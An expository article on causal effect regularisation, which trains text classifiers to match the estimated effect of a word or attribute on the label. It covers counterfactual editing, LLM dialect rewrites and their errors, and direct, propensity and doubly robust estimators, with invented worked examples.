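# Causal effect regularisation of text classifiers: training a model to match the estimated effect of a word or attribute

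## Why a classifier overweights a word, and what it means to match an effect

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative to a film review, or toxic or harmless to an online comment. It learns from examples that people have labelled, and it picks up whatever wording tends to occur with each label. A word can often occur with a label but have little effect on it, so the classifier can give that word too much weight. Causal effect regularisation is a family of training methods for this problem. Users first estimate how much a chosen word by itself changes the true label, using tools from causal inference (the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from correlations), and then train the classifier so that adding or deleting the word changes its prediction by about that amount.

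IMDB film reviews often contain a score such as "8/10". Bansal and Sharma (2023) discuss two such reviews in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*. The first contains a good score but is negative overall, so a classifier that associates high scores with positive reviews will probably get it wrong. In the second, the prose could be read as positive or negative, and "8/10" is a useful clue to the reviewer's opinion. Deleting every score from the data would therefore help the classifier with the first review but hurt it with the second.

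Bansal and Sharma kept only reviews with a score of 7 to 9 or of 2 to 4, and in that set the presence of a high score predicted the sentiment with 90% accuracy. They then trained BERT, Google's pretrained language model, in the ordinary way. Switching the score on raised the model's predicted probability of a positive review by about 72 percentage points on average, while they estimated the true change at about 53. "Overweighting" means a gap of this kind. They object to removing the score because its estimated true effect is still large.

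### Standard training and the correlations it absorbs

Some notation helps here. Call the whole text Z and split it into the feature T, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent, and the rest of the text, X. The true label is Y, and f is the classifier. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the f with the lowest average error on the n training examples:

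(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(Zᵢ), Yᵢ)

where ℓ is a loss that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Nothing in this sum refers to causes. As Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, put it, the method assumes that future data will look like the training data, and it exploits every correlation in the pool.

Some of those correlations are spurious. The name "Spielberg" is correlated with positive reviews because many of Steven Spielberg's films got good ones, but the name does not make a review positive. Wang and Culotta (2020) give this example in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, and call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. Bansal and Sharma use "spurious" more loosely, applying it also to features that do matter, such as emoticons in sentiment classification,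 when the classifier gives them too much weight. These features are the reason to match an effect, since a feature with no effect could simply be removed.

Examples that follow the correlation form the majority group, and examples that break it form the minority group. A positive review containing "Spielberg" belongs to the majority, and a negative one to the minority. Overall accuracy can be high even when the classifier fails on most of the minority, because there are few such texts. Accuracy then drops if minority texts become more common. Wang and Culotta point out that if Spielberg makes a bad film, reviews of it will contain his name and be negative.

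Bansal and Sharma attribute the link between a score and the prose around it to the writer's intent. Someone who wants to praise a film will tend to choose positive adjectives and may well type "9/10" too. Intent, which nobody observes directly, is then a confounder, something that influences both the feature and the rest of the text or the label. Frees and Pollack (2025), in *CausalSent*, doubt that intent is the only link, because in ordinary language earlier words also shape later ones.

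Data collection can also create a correlation. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives the hypothetical example of a training set limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre will predict the rating in this sample even if it doesn't among films in general.

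### Correlation, label effect and learned effect

To ask what a word does by itself, one compares a text with its counterfactual text, a copy in which only the feature has changed. For a review (X, 1) that contains "8/10", the counterfactual is (X, 0), the same review without the score. The label effect is the average change in the true label under this switch:

τ = E[Y | X, do(T = 1)] − E[Y | X, do(T = 0)], averaged over X

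The "do" marks an intervention. It asks what label readers would give if someone inserted the score into the text, which is a different question from what label the texts that already have a score happen to carry. If inserting "8/10" into a thousand reviews would turn fifty labels from negative to positive and none the other way, τ is 0.05. The learned effect is the same comparison made on the classifier:

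E[f(X, 1) − f(X, 0)]

If adding the score to a text raises the classifier's probability of "positive" from 0.40 to 0.70 on average, the learned effect is 0.30. Anyone with the trained classifier can compute this number. The label effect is much harder to estimate, because the dataset usually has only one version of each text, with one label.

The invented figures below, for 200 reviews, show how much a correlation can differ from an effect. We assume that within each kind of prose, reviews with and without a score are otherwise alike. The last two columns show how many reviews each of two crude classifiers labels correctly.

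| Rest of the text | High score in it? | Reviews | Positive labels | Correct, using the rest of the text only | Correct, using the score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Yes | 80 | 76 (95%) | 76 | 76 |
| Favourable | No | 20 | 18 (90%) | 18 | 2 |
| Unfavourable | Yes | 20 | 3 (15%) | 17 | 3 |
| Unfavourable | No | 80 | 8 (10%) | 72 | 72 |

Of the 100 reviews with a high score, 79 are positive, compared with 26 of the 100 without one, a difference of 53 percentage points. The difference is only 5 points when we compare reviews with similar prose. The positive share rises from 90% to 95% among reviews with favourable prose, and from 10% to 15% among those with unfavourable prose. The label effect is therefore 0.05. The other 48 points arise because people who write favourable prose also tend to add a high score.

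Real words behave similarly. In the IMDB data, Frees and Pollack found that the word "love" goes with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label, but they estimated its effect at 2.9%. When they read a random selection of reviews containing "love", most uses of the word had little to do with the reviewer's opinion. Some described characters falling in love, and others named the film *Love Actually*. One of their minority examples is a negative review that mentions "the girl he loves" and calls the man an awful actor. This reading was informal, and nobody knows the true effect of "love", but a small effect seems more believable than a large one.

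A correlation in the data is also a poor guide to the learned effect. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but that alone doesn't show whether a classifier trained on MNLI depends on the word. To test for dependence on such patterns, they edited them out of the text and checked how the predictions changed. Of the two models they tested, BERT depended on 9 of the 10 patterns they checked, and RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data, depended on 6. Neither depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence followed by "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was about 10.

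On film reviews, the same test found no dependence on any of the sentiment words it covered, though these correlate strongly with the label. However, the edits had to preserve the meaning of the text, so "wonderful" could be replaced with another word of praise, which would probably change the prediction little. Deleting the word without replacing it could give a different learned effect, because the measured effect always depends on the exact edit.

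### Why equally accurate classifiers can disagree

Suppose the sample above had contained only its first and last rows, the reviews that follow the correlation. The classifier that uses only the prose and the one that uses only the score would each get 148 of 160 right, or 92.5%, so standard training would not favour either. On the 40 reviews left out, the prose classifier gets 35 right and the score classifier gets 5. Their learned effects are 0 and 1 respectively, while the label effect is 0.05.

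D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI. All of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI examples, but their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on cases such as recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

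D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100 copies that differed only in their random training seeds, and again found large differences on tests of this sort. The rank correlation between a copy's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy on HANS, a test set built so that shortcuts such as word overlap fail, was 0.07. Choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would therefore do almost nothing to pick out a robust one. These shortcuts concern sentence structure more than single words, but if the training loss can't be used to rank the copies on one kind of shortcut, there is no obvious reason it would work for the other.

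To justify intervening, Bansal and Sharma assume that annotators decide the label from the text alone. If so, the function that labels every text correctly, with or without the score, has the correct effect and is also the most accurate predictor. Standard training misses it because many functions fit the training data, and information about the label effect narrows the choice. Correcting the learned effect therefore need not reduce accuracy.

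This does not always hold. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the most accurate predictor on the training distribution needs the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues built such cases, including one where they inserted tokens into texts according to the label, so that the token carried information about the label but had no effect on it. Across their nine set-ups, a training method that discards unstable correlations lost between 2.2 and 11.7 points of accuracy on data like the training data, but did better than standard training in all nine once the correlation reversed. So how much accuracy a model loses by matching an effect depends partly on how the correlation arose, which practitioners often do not know.

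### Moving the target from zero to the label effect

Most earlier debiasing methods try to make the prediction indifferent to the suspect feature. Some strip the feature out of the model's internal representation, others reweight or subsample the training examples, but in the notation above they all push the learned effect towards zero. Causal effect regularisation asks for this instead:

E[f(X, 1) − f(X, 0)] = τ

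For "Spielberg" τ should be about zero and the two aims coincide. For "8/10" they come apart.

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) also argue in *Causal Effect Regularization* that methods that detect suspect attributes automatically must sort each one into "spurious" or "not spurious", so an attribute sorted incorrectly gets the opposite of the treatment it needs. One such attribute might be the race of a tweet's writer, which may correlate with the sentiment label in one of their datasets. If the target follows the estimated effect of each attribute, this sorting is unnecessary, and a somewhat wrong estimate should lead to a somewhat wrong target. This argument doesn't establish how wrong the estimates can be before the method stops helping.

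A weakness of this idea is that τ is a single average over reviews in which the effect should differ. In the opening example, a score should matter little in a plainly negative review and a good deal in an ambiguous one. A classifier could match the average and still handle each review badly. Frees and Pollack read their sample of "love" reviews and concluded that effects vary greatly with context and that estimates that account for this would probably be more useful.

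The approach grew out of several lines of work. Wang and Culotta compared sentences with similar contexts and different words, such as a positive one about a "refreshing" film and a negative one about something "rare", and used effect estimates from these pairs to help separate spurious words from genuine ones. Veitch and colleagues defined counterfactual invariance, the requirement that a prediction stay the same when something that should not matter is changed. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues, in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* (2021; conference version 2022), allowed target effects other than zero. In their example, a network that predicts body mass index from data on very active runners learns that eating more makes people thinner. An expert supplies the shape of the true effect, and training makes the network match it.

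In 2023, Feature Effect Augmentation (FEAG), by Bansal and Sharma, and AutoACER, by Kumar and colleagues, replaced the expert with an estimate from the data. Amit Sharma of Microsoft Research co-authored both papers, as well as the one by Kancheti and colleagues. CausalSent replicated and extended FEAG in 2025, but focused more on the accuracy of the estimates than on debiasing.

The practitioner first chooses a feature, either from knowledge of the subject or with a tool that ranks the words a trained classifier depends on most, and then writes counterfactual texts with the feature switched. A statistical model estimates the label effect. The practitioner sets the target, which is usually that estimate but may be zero or another value if fairness or policy requires it. Training then moves the learned effect towards the target. AutoACER does this with a penalty in the loss, while FEAG's main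 version adds the counterfactual texts to the training data and flips some of their labels at a rate that produces the desired effect. Finally, the practitioner checks the classifier on fresh texts, both overall and for the minority group. As Bansal and Sharma acknowledge, a faulty counterfactual text can give a wrong estimate, and the classifier will then learn to match it.

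## Choosing the feature and writing the counterfactual texts

Causal effect regularisation needs a list of features before it can estimate their effects. Bansal and Sharma chose film scores and the word "kill" themselves, but suggest also taking the top few tokens (words or pieces of words) from a saliency method, which scores how much each token contributed to a standard classifier's prediction. UNMASK automates a similar search.

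Kumar and colleagues' method starts from attributes, such as race or religion, that someone has already named and labelled in the training data. They describe it as automated detection of spurious correlations, but it automates only the decision about how much each attribute should influence the classifier.

Saliency finds only words that the standard classifier already uses heavily. This makes it suitable for finding overweighted words, but not for an attribute like dialect, where the classifier's dependence may be spread over dozens of tokens that each rank low. A high rank also doesn't prove that a word is overweighted, since a word like "wonderful" should rank high in a sentiment classifier.

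### A classifier for words

Wang and Culotta tried to separate words like "wonderful" from words like "Spielberg" with a second classifier, which takes words as input instead of texts. They first trained a logistic regression, a simple model that gives each word one coefficient, on four datasets of short texts. They kept only the words with large coefficients, which left 270 to 366 candidates per dataset.

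For each sentence s containing a candidate word w, they looked for the most similar sentence without it. They compared only the five words on either side of w, leaving out w itself, and measured similarity with BERT's internal representations. The fragment "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" was closest to "it works under the direction of kevin". Both are positive, so this pair suggests that "Spielberg" has no effect. The estimated effect of w is the average difference between the labels in its N pairs:

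τ_w = (1/N) Σ (y_s − y_s*)

In this formula, s* is the match for s, and the labels are 1 and −1. If four of ten pairs combine a positive sentence with a negative match and the labels agree in the other six, τ_w is 0.8, which is 0.4 on the 0-to-1 scale used so far. τ_w differs slightly from the label effect τ defined earlier because the match has another word, such as "kevin", in place of w rather than a gap, and the rest of the sentence also differs a little.

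Many words have no good match, which makes the estimate unreliable, so Wang and Culotta also gave the word classifier a version of the estimate weighted by similarity, another from the five best matches, several measures of how close the matches were, and the word's original coefficient. Two annotators marked words as spurious or genuine, agreeing on 96% of them, and the classifier learned from these judgements. The table shows the classifier's AUC, the chance that it rates a random spurious word as more likely to be spurious than a random genuine one (0.5 for guessing).

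| Dataset | Spurious words | Genuine words | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, trained on the other dataset for that task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews (sentiment) | 90 | 174 | 0.776 | 0.741 |
| Kindle reviews (sentiment) | 119 | 100 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Wikipedia comments (toxicity) | 40 | 73 | 0.823 | 0.726 |
| Tweets (toxicity) | 72 | 45 | 0.686 | 0.744 |

These scores are moderate, but all the words were already strongly correlated with the label, so correlation alone could not have sorted them. Training on the other dataset helped in two cases and hurt in two, which suggests annotators would not have to start again in each new domain.

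The closeness of the matches was more informative than the estimated effect. In the IMDB word classifier, with all inputs on the same scale, average similarity had a coefficient of 1.3 and the effect estimate had a coefficient of 0.8. Using the effect estimates alone also gave lower accuracy than using all the inputs. Matching is a cruder estimator than those FEAG and AutoACER use, but these results are still a reason to be cautious about interpreting a single estimated effect per word.

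Wang and Culotta then removed words from the original text classifier, starting with those most likely to be spurious. AUC on minority sentences rose by up to 20 points for IMDB and 30 for Kindle. On majority sentences it fell by about 20 points for both datasets, and because there were more of them, performance on all sentences gradually declined. The word classifier's mistakes would do less harm if a practitioner used it only to shortlist words, then estimated the effect of each one.

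### Switching the feature

An edit is most exact when it changes a marker that the practitioner has added to the text. In Bansal and Sharma's IMDB data, the word "Treated" replaces a high score, and an empty string replaces a low one. They describe in their appendix a marker at the start of every text in all their datasets, which they switch to make the counterfactual. "Treated The plot drags" would become "Untreated The plot drags", and no other word can change by accident.

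The drawback is that the experiment then tests the marker rather than the written scores. BERT probably learned something about "8/10" in pretraining, but it has to learn what "Treated" means from 1,354 training reviews. The marker also removes the difference between 7/10 and 9/10. Every review in this set originally had a score, so the reviews without "Treated" had low scores rather than no score. The estimated effect of about 53 points is therefore for a high score compared with a low one.

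Masking replaces the word with a neutral placeholder. "They want to kill the bill" becomes "They want to ___ the bill", where the blank stands for the special token that BERT learned to fill in during pretraining. The sentence keeps its length and structure. However, BERT may well predict the missing word from the rest of the sentence, so some of the word's influence could remain.

Kumar and colleagues made counterfactual texts from CivilComments, a collection of online comments rated for toxicity, by deleting listed words from the comments. They used separate lists for race, gender and religion. The race list has "black", "white", "supremacists" and some offensive terms, but also "obama", "clinton", "trump" and "john". Kumar and colleagues don't explain the names, which may be included because they often appear in comments about race. "John" is also on the religion list. Deleting "trump"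 from "trump is a liar" changes who is under attack and has nothing to do with race. The gender list includes pronouns, so "his mother said he was a good man" becomes "said was a good".

The edit also doesn't match the attribute. The data code race as black or white, but the edit deletes words for both. A comment about Black people ends up being about no particular group, when the counterfactual should be the same comment about white people. Kumar and colleagues expected the effect on toxicity to be zero because changing a person's race should not make a comment toxic. That reasoning doesn't apply to deleting "supremacists". They planned to replace the deletions with more natural edits from a language model.

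They had already used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to change the race-specific information in each tweet in Twitter-AAE. This dataset contains tweets with sentiment labels and uses dialect, African American English (AAE) or standard American English, as a proxy for the writer's race. The table gives the relevant part of each of the four results they print.

| Original | Rewrite | What changed, or failed to change |
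|---|---|---|
| "just thought i'd let you know", then a placeholder | "Jus' thought I'd letchu know. #CrackerBarrelCravings" | A new hashtag about craving the food |
| "girl don't sit there and listen to him" | "Girl, don't siddity there listenin' to him" | "Sit" has become a word for being stuck-up |
| "we don't wanna neva end" | "We don't want it to ever end." | A new "it", so that something other than "we" would end |
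| "reggie evan still thnk" | "Reggie Evans still regard" | A typo has gone and the verb is more formal, but it still lacks its "-s" |

*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024) explains "saditty" as a word for Black people who put on airs, so the sentence about lacrosse no longer makes sense. The paper also lists a present-tense verb without "-s", as in "he eat", as a feature of AAE. GPT-3.5 was supposed to remove the dialect from the tweet about Reggie Evans, but it left this feature in.

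Four examples are too few to estimate an error rate. GPT-3.5 is also old, and a current model would probably not write "siddity". But *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which models' attempts at the dialect often contained grammatical mistakes and reinforced stereotypes. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) reports that models' scores on reasoning tests fall much less when dialect features are inserted by rule than when people rewrite the same questions in the dialect. A classifier might therefore pass a test on synthetic dialect and still treat real speakers' tweets differently.

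Rewrites for other purposes also contain errors. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four language-processing researchers judged whether rewritten claims kept their original meaning. They accepted 81.8% of the rewrites, and 74.5% of those written under an instruction to impress reviewers. Their agreement was low (κ = 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the figures are rough. *iFlip* (2026) examines generators that edit a text until a model changes its prediction, and finds that older ones often changed only part of the mention of a person or thing. The leftover verb form in the tweet about Reggie Evans is a similar error.

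### What bad edits do to the estimate and the penalty

AutoACER uses the same rewritten tweets to estimate the label effect with the Riesz estimator, to compute the penalty, which compares the classifier's predictions on the two versions of each tweet, and to evaluate the classifier by ΔProb, the change in predicted probability when the feature is switched. An editing error can therefore affect all three steps without causing any visible disagreement between them.

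Suppose dialect has no effect on sentiment, but every rewrite from standard English into AAE also adds an enthusiastic hashtag, which makes a positive label 10 percentage points more likely. The estimated effect of dialect for these tweets will be near 0.10. A classifier can match this target by responding to either the hashtag or the dialect, because the two always change together. If the practitioner sets the target to zero instead, the penalty will train the classifier to ignore enthusiastic hashtags, which are real evidence of sentiment.

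If an edit is incomplete, a classifier can still depend on the features left unchanged. Both versions of the tweet about Reggie Evans lack the "-s", so a classifier could rely on its absence without increasing the penalty, and ΔProb would not show this.

Some errors cancel in the average but not in the penalty. *CLEAR* (2025), which examines how language models rewrite arguments, cites earlier findings that their text tends to be more positive than people's. Say that every rewrite raises the probability of a positive label by δ, whichever way the feature is switched, and take a classifier that responds correctly to both the feature and the tone. For texts that had the feature, the difference between the versions with and without it is τ − δ. For texts that lacked it, the difference is τ + δ. With equal numbers of each, the average is exactly τ. But AutoACER squares the gap between each pair's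 difference and the target, so this correct classifier still incurs an average penalty of

½(−δ)² + ½(δ)² = δ²

It can reduce this by responding less to tone, which is the last thing a sentiment classifier should do.

Models also react to rewording alone. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1%. They call every edit of this kind a compound treatment because it combines the intended change with incidental changes of wording. The problem grows with the size of the edit. On one question about whether patients could look after themselves at home, a smaller model changed 6% of its answers when the paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they altered 60%. Deleting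 one word leaves much less room for this noise than rewriting a whole tweet.

### What counts as one feature

To limit such errors, Bansal and Sharma experimented only with tokens and left more complex features until generation methods improve. A token is easier to switch than a dialect, but it can represent more than one feature.

"Love" can express praise or describe part of the plot, as in the IMDB reviews in the previous section. Wang and Culotta give the example of "joke", which is positive when someone tells funny jokes and negative in "This movie is a joke". If "joke" raised the chance of a positive label by 30 points in half its uses and lowered it by 30 in the rest, its average effect would be zero. Matching that average would teach the classifier to ignore the word in both senses. A practitioner could treat the two senses as separate features, but would then need a way to tell them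 apart and would have fewer examples of each.

Choosing a word as the feature also means deciding which related words to include. Bansal and Sharma's examples of comments with "kill" include "killed" and "killing", which seems sensible, but "murder" would count as part of the rest of the text. If the classifier learns to rely less on "kill", it may rely more on "murder". A word's effect can also depend on the words around it. Deleting "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning, while deleting it from "not a film I had heard of" hardly matters for sentiment. Separate average effects for "not" and "good" would therefore not describe their combined effect.

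Dialect is harder still because it combines many features. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* lists features of AAE including distinctive words, "be" for repeated events ("they be waking up too early"), leaving out "is" ("she tall"), "ain't", and multiple negatives. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) points out that the dialect also varies by region, and adds a use of "steady" that linguists first studied in Black communities in California. Two rewrites of a tweet might use quite different features. Both would count as switching T from 0 to 1, but they could have different effects. Yang and colleagues argue that the effect of such an attribute is not uniquely defined until someone specifies how to put it into words. A team that cares about dialect could start with one construction, such as leaving out "is", which it can add or undo by rule. The estimate would be cleaner, but it would cover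 only that construction.

### Rewriting twice

Some editing errors can be corrected for even if they aren't prevented. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how reward models, which score the answers of language models, respond to attributes such as sentiment or length. They told GPT-4o to rewrite texts by changing only the attribute, but it also corrected typos. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore includes the effect of better spelling. To correct for this, they rewrite the text a second time, returning the attribute to its original value, and compare the two rewrites.

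Let Re(z, t) be a rewrite of text z that sets the feature to t. For a text that has the feature, the estimate is

f(Re(Re(z, 0), 1)) − f(Re(z, 0))

and for a text that lacks it,

f(Re(z, 1)) − f(Re(Re(z, 1), 0))

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, with "starts with a vowel" as the feature, since that should not affect the score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6 originally, −5.6 after GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, and −5.6 again after a second rewrite restored the initial vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the vowel, all of it due to the typos. Comparing the two rewrites gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the error of the single-rewrite method grew as they added more typos, while that of the double-rewrite method stayed near zero.

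They also tried it on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, with length as the feature. They resampled the reviews to strengthen the correlation between being long and being positive. The estimate from simply comparing long and short reviews was highly sensitive to this correlation. Both rewriting methods estimated effects near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew. Rewriting 25,000 IMDB reviews twice cost about $60.

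Their proof that the estimate is unbiased assumes that the side changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score without interacting with the feature. Correcting typos probably comes close to meeting these assumptions. The dialect edits probably don't, since GPT-3.5 added nonstandard spellings when it wrote AAE and removed them when it wrote standard English, so a second rewrite would not cancel these changes. Some texts also have no clear value of the attribute. After two rewrites for sentiment, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size".

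RATE is also limited for causal effect regularisation because nobody has labelled the rewrites, so it gives the learned effect and not the label effect. A practitioner could still use pairs of rewrites in the penalty, instead of an original and its rewrite, so that both texts have their typos corrected. Neither FEAG nor AutoACER uses such pairs.

### Checks before training

The obvious check is to read a random sample of pairs, including edits in both directions. *VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to correct biases in language models that grade text. It distinguishes accidental changes to the content being graded from other unintended changes, and advises keeping both small compared with the intended change. For a sentiment classifier, readers would look first for anything new that bears on the reviewer's opinion, then for changes in style or length, and for traces of the feature that the edit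 should have removed. More than one person should read each pair, because the four researchers agreed so little about rewritten claims.

A program can search all the pairs for leftover words and count new hashtags and exclamation marks. It can also measure how much of the text survived. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses the formula

1 − (edit distance) / (length of the longer text)

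where edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Counting in words, changing one word in twenty gives 0.95. A low score picks out pairs worth reading, but a high one guarantees little, since turning "sit" into "siddity" is a one-word edit.

Before adding any penalty, one can run the standard classifier on the pairs. Reber and colleagues compared the scores of original texts with those of the same texts after two rewrites. The scores should be similar, and a shift means that the rewriter is changing something else that the model responds to. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the effect of the edit with that of paraphrases that alter the same share of tokens. In their reanalysis of a medical dataset, the targeted edit changed the output more than paraphrasing did in only 5 of 120 tests, none of which involved gender. The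 comparison can still detect a real effect. In short biographies of professors and nurses, changing the gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Paraphrases sometimes alter the meaning, which makes the test too strict, so an edit can fail it even when the classifier uses the feature.

Annotators can also label a few hundred of the counterfactual texts. With 200 pairs, if switching the feature changes 5% of the labels, always in the same direction, the standard error of the measured effect is about 1.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a badly wrong estimate of τ for a word like "Spielberg". The pairs whose labels changed are the ones to read first, because they show whether the feature or something else in the edit caused the change.

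## Estimating the effect of a word on the label

Annotators can measure the label effect directly by labelling both versions of each text. FEAG, AutoACER and CausalSent avoid that expense by estimating the effect from ordinary training data. Before choosing an estimator, a practitioner needs to know whether the effect is identified, meaning that an unlimited amount of such data would be enough to determine it.

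### When the data identify the effect

Kumar and colleagues approach this with three causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In the first, the attribute and some hidden influences shape the text, and the label depends on the text alone. Toxicity labels fit this graph if annotators see nothing but the comment. A writer's anger may explain both the word "kill" and the violent language around it, but it can affect the label only through the words on the page. In that case

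P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ P(Y | Z = z) P(Z = z | do(T = t))

where the sum runs over whole texts z. (Kumar and colleagues write A for the attribute and X for the whole text.) The proof relies on one fact. Given the text, the label doesn't depend on the hidden influences, or on whether the writer typed "kill" or an experimenter inserted it. P(Y | Z) is therefore the same for natural and edited texts, and the hidden influences drop out of the sum.

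The second factor comes from the counterfactual texts. τ is the average probability that readers call a comment toxic when "kill" is inserted into every comment, minus the average when it is removed from every comment. The first factor, P(Y | Z), is harder to estimate because it is what the classifier is being trained to predict, and the edits produce texts unlike most of the training data. So the identity lets us recover τ if the edits are good and the data are plentiful, but a few thousand comments may not be enough.

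In the second graph, the label depends directly on attributes that the dataset records. Suppose a forum marks comments as toxic by a rule about threats and insults, and comments in capitals tend to contain both. Capitals then correlate with toxicity, but the correlation disappears when one compares comments with the same combination of threats and insults. Writing V for all the other attributes,

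P(Y | do(T = t)) = Σ P(V = v) P(Y | T = t, V = v)

This needs no edited texts, but the dataset has to record every attribute that affects the label.

The third graph adds a hidden variable that influences both the attribute and the label without passing through the text. Kumar and colleagues built a dataset of this kind from random words. Each sentence names fruit or flowers, contains words of praise or criticism, and names film genres such as comedy or horror. The label depends on the fruit or flowers and on the praise or criticism. The genre has no effect on the label, but it agrees with the praise or criticism in a proportion κ of sentences. Kumar and colleagues then deleted the praise and criticism from the text and the data.

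Under the label probabilities that Kumar and colleagues set, switching from criticism to praise raises the chance of label 1 by 0.69, whether the sentence names fruit or flowers. When the words of praise or criticism are removed, the genre still predicts which they were, so the chance of label 1 differs between genres by 0.69(2κ − 1) for sentences that are otherwise alike. At κ = 0.99 that difference is 0.68, and the two estimators they tried gave 0.67 and 0.70, although the true effect of the genre is zero. A better estimator or more data would not have helped, because both estimators had measured the remaining association accurately.

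### Labels that come before the text

Kumar and colleagues also warn that their method has no guarantee when the label generates the text. IMDB sentiment labels are close to this case, because they come from each reviewer's star rating and not from later readers of the review. The reviewer's opinion produces both the rating and the text. Adding "8/10" to a finished review doesn't change the star rating, so, taken literally, the effect of any word on these labels is zero.

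On IMDB, the estimators measure how much a word adds to a prediction of the rating, given the rest of the review. The 53 points that Bansal and Sharma estimated for a high score therefore reflect how strongly the score predicts the label more than its effect on the label. They say that the causal graph of IMDB is unknown. Frees and Pollack assume that the writer's intent affects the label only through the text, which would be reasonable if readers had supplied the labels.

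The estimate can still be useful, because a classifier that weights evidence properly may predict well. But the strength of the evidence can change even if readers would judge every review the same way as before. If people on another site often quote the critics' average score, "8/10" will be weaker evidence of the reviewer's own rating there. To learn the effect on readers, a practitioner would need readers to label at least a sample of the reviews.

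### One example and three estimators

The invented figures below describe 1,000 comments whose labels do come from readers. The weights in the last column belong to the propensity estimator.

| Rest of the comment | "Kill" in it? | Comments | Toxic | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | Yes | 160 | 128 (80%) | 1.25 |
| Violent | No | 40 | 28 (70%) | −5 |
| Calm | Yes | 40 | 8 (20%) | 20 |
| Calm | No | 760 | 76 (10%) | −1.05 |

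Of the 200 comments with "kill", 136 are toxic (68%), compared with 104 of the 800 without it (13%), a raw gap of 0.55. Among comments with similar wording, however, "kill" raises the toxicity rate by only 0.10, which is the label effect.

The direct estimator trains a model g to predict the label, then averages the change in its predictions under the switch:

(1/n) Σ [g(Xᵢ, 1) − g(Xᵢ, 0)]

If g has learned the four rates in the table, the direct estimate is 0.10. But if g uses only the word, it predicts 0.68 with "kill" and 0.13 without it, so the direct estimate is 0.55. This is the same effect that a standard classifier learns, so using it as the target would train the final classifier to make the same error.

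The propensity estimator does without a model of the label. It models the propensity e(X) = P(T = 1 | X), the probability that the word appears given the rest of the text. In the example this is 0.8 for violent comments and 0.05 for calm ones. Each text gets the weight

α(Z) = T/e(X) − (1 − T)/(1 − e(X))

and the estimate is the average of α(Z)Y. Only one calm comment in 20 contains "kill", so each of them counts 20 times, and the 40 together stand for all 800. The first part of the weight thus recovers the average label that the comments would have if all of them contained the word, and the second part does the same for its absence. The result is

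(1.25 × 128 + 20 × 8 − 5 × 28 − 1.05 × 76) / 1,000 = (160 + 160 − 140 − 80) / 1,000 = 0.10

A few comments can strongly influence this estimate. Each toxic label among the 40 calm comments with "kill" adds 0.02, so the estimate would be 0.14 if ten of them were toxic instead of eight. Even with perfect weights, the estimate's standard error is about 0.05, half the size of the effect. The weights also require overlap, meaning that every kind of text can occur both with and without the word. As e(X) approaches 0 or 1, one of the weights grows without limit. Bansal and Sharma give the example of a text about a happy event, where "kill" would almost never appear.

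The doubly robust estimator combines the two methods. It starts with the direct estimate and adds a weighted average of the model's residuals, the gaps between the actual labels and its predictions:

τ̂ = (1/n) Σ [g(Xᵢ, 1) − g(Xᵢ, 0)] + (1/n) Σ α(Zᵢ)(Yᵢ − g(Zᵢ))

The model that uses only the word gives the calm comments with "kill" a 68% chance of being toxic, but only 20% are. These 40 comments contribute 40 × 20 × (0.20 − 0.68) / 1,000 = −0.384 to the correction. The 40 violent comments without "kill" contribute −0.114, and the other 920 comments contribute +0.048. The total correction is −0.45, which lowers the estimate from 0.55 to 0.10.

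Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2021), in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz*, express the remaining bias as a product of two errors. If g₀ is the true average label for each text and α₀ the correct weight, the bias is

−E[(α(Z) − α₀(Z))(g(Z) − g₀(Z))]

The bias is zero if either the weights or the model of the label is right, which is why the estimator is called "doubly robust". If both are wrong, some bias remains. Suppose the model of the label uses only the word, and the practitioner also estimates the propensity for calm comments as 0.10 instead of 0.05. The weight on the 40 rare comments falls from 20 to 10, the correction shrinks to −0.26, and the estimate is 0.29.

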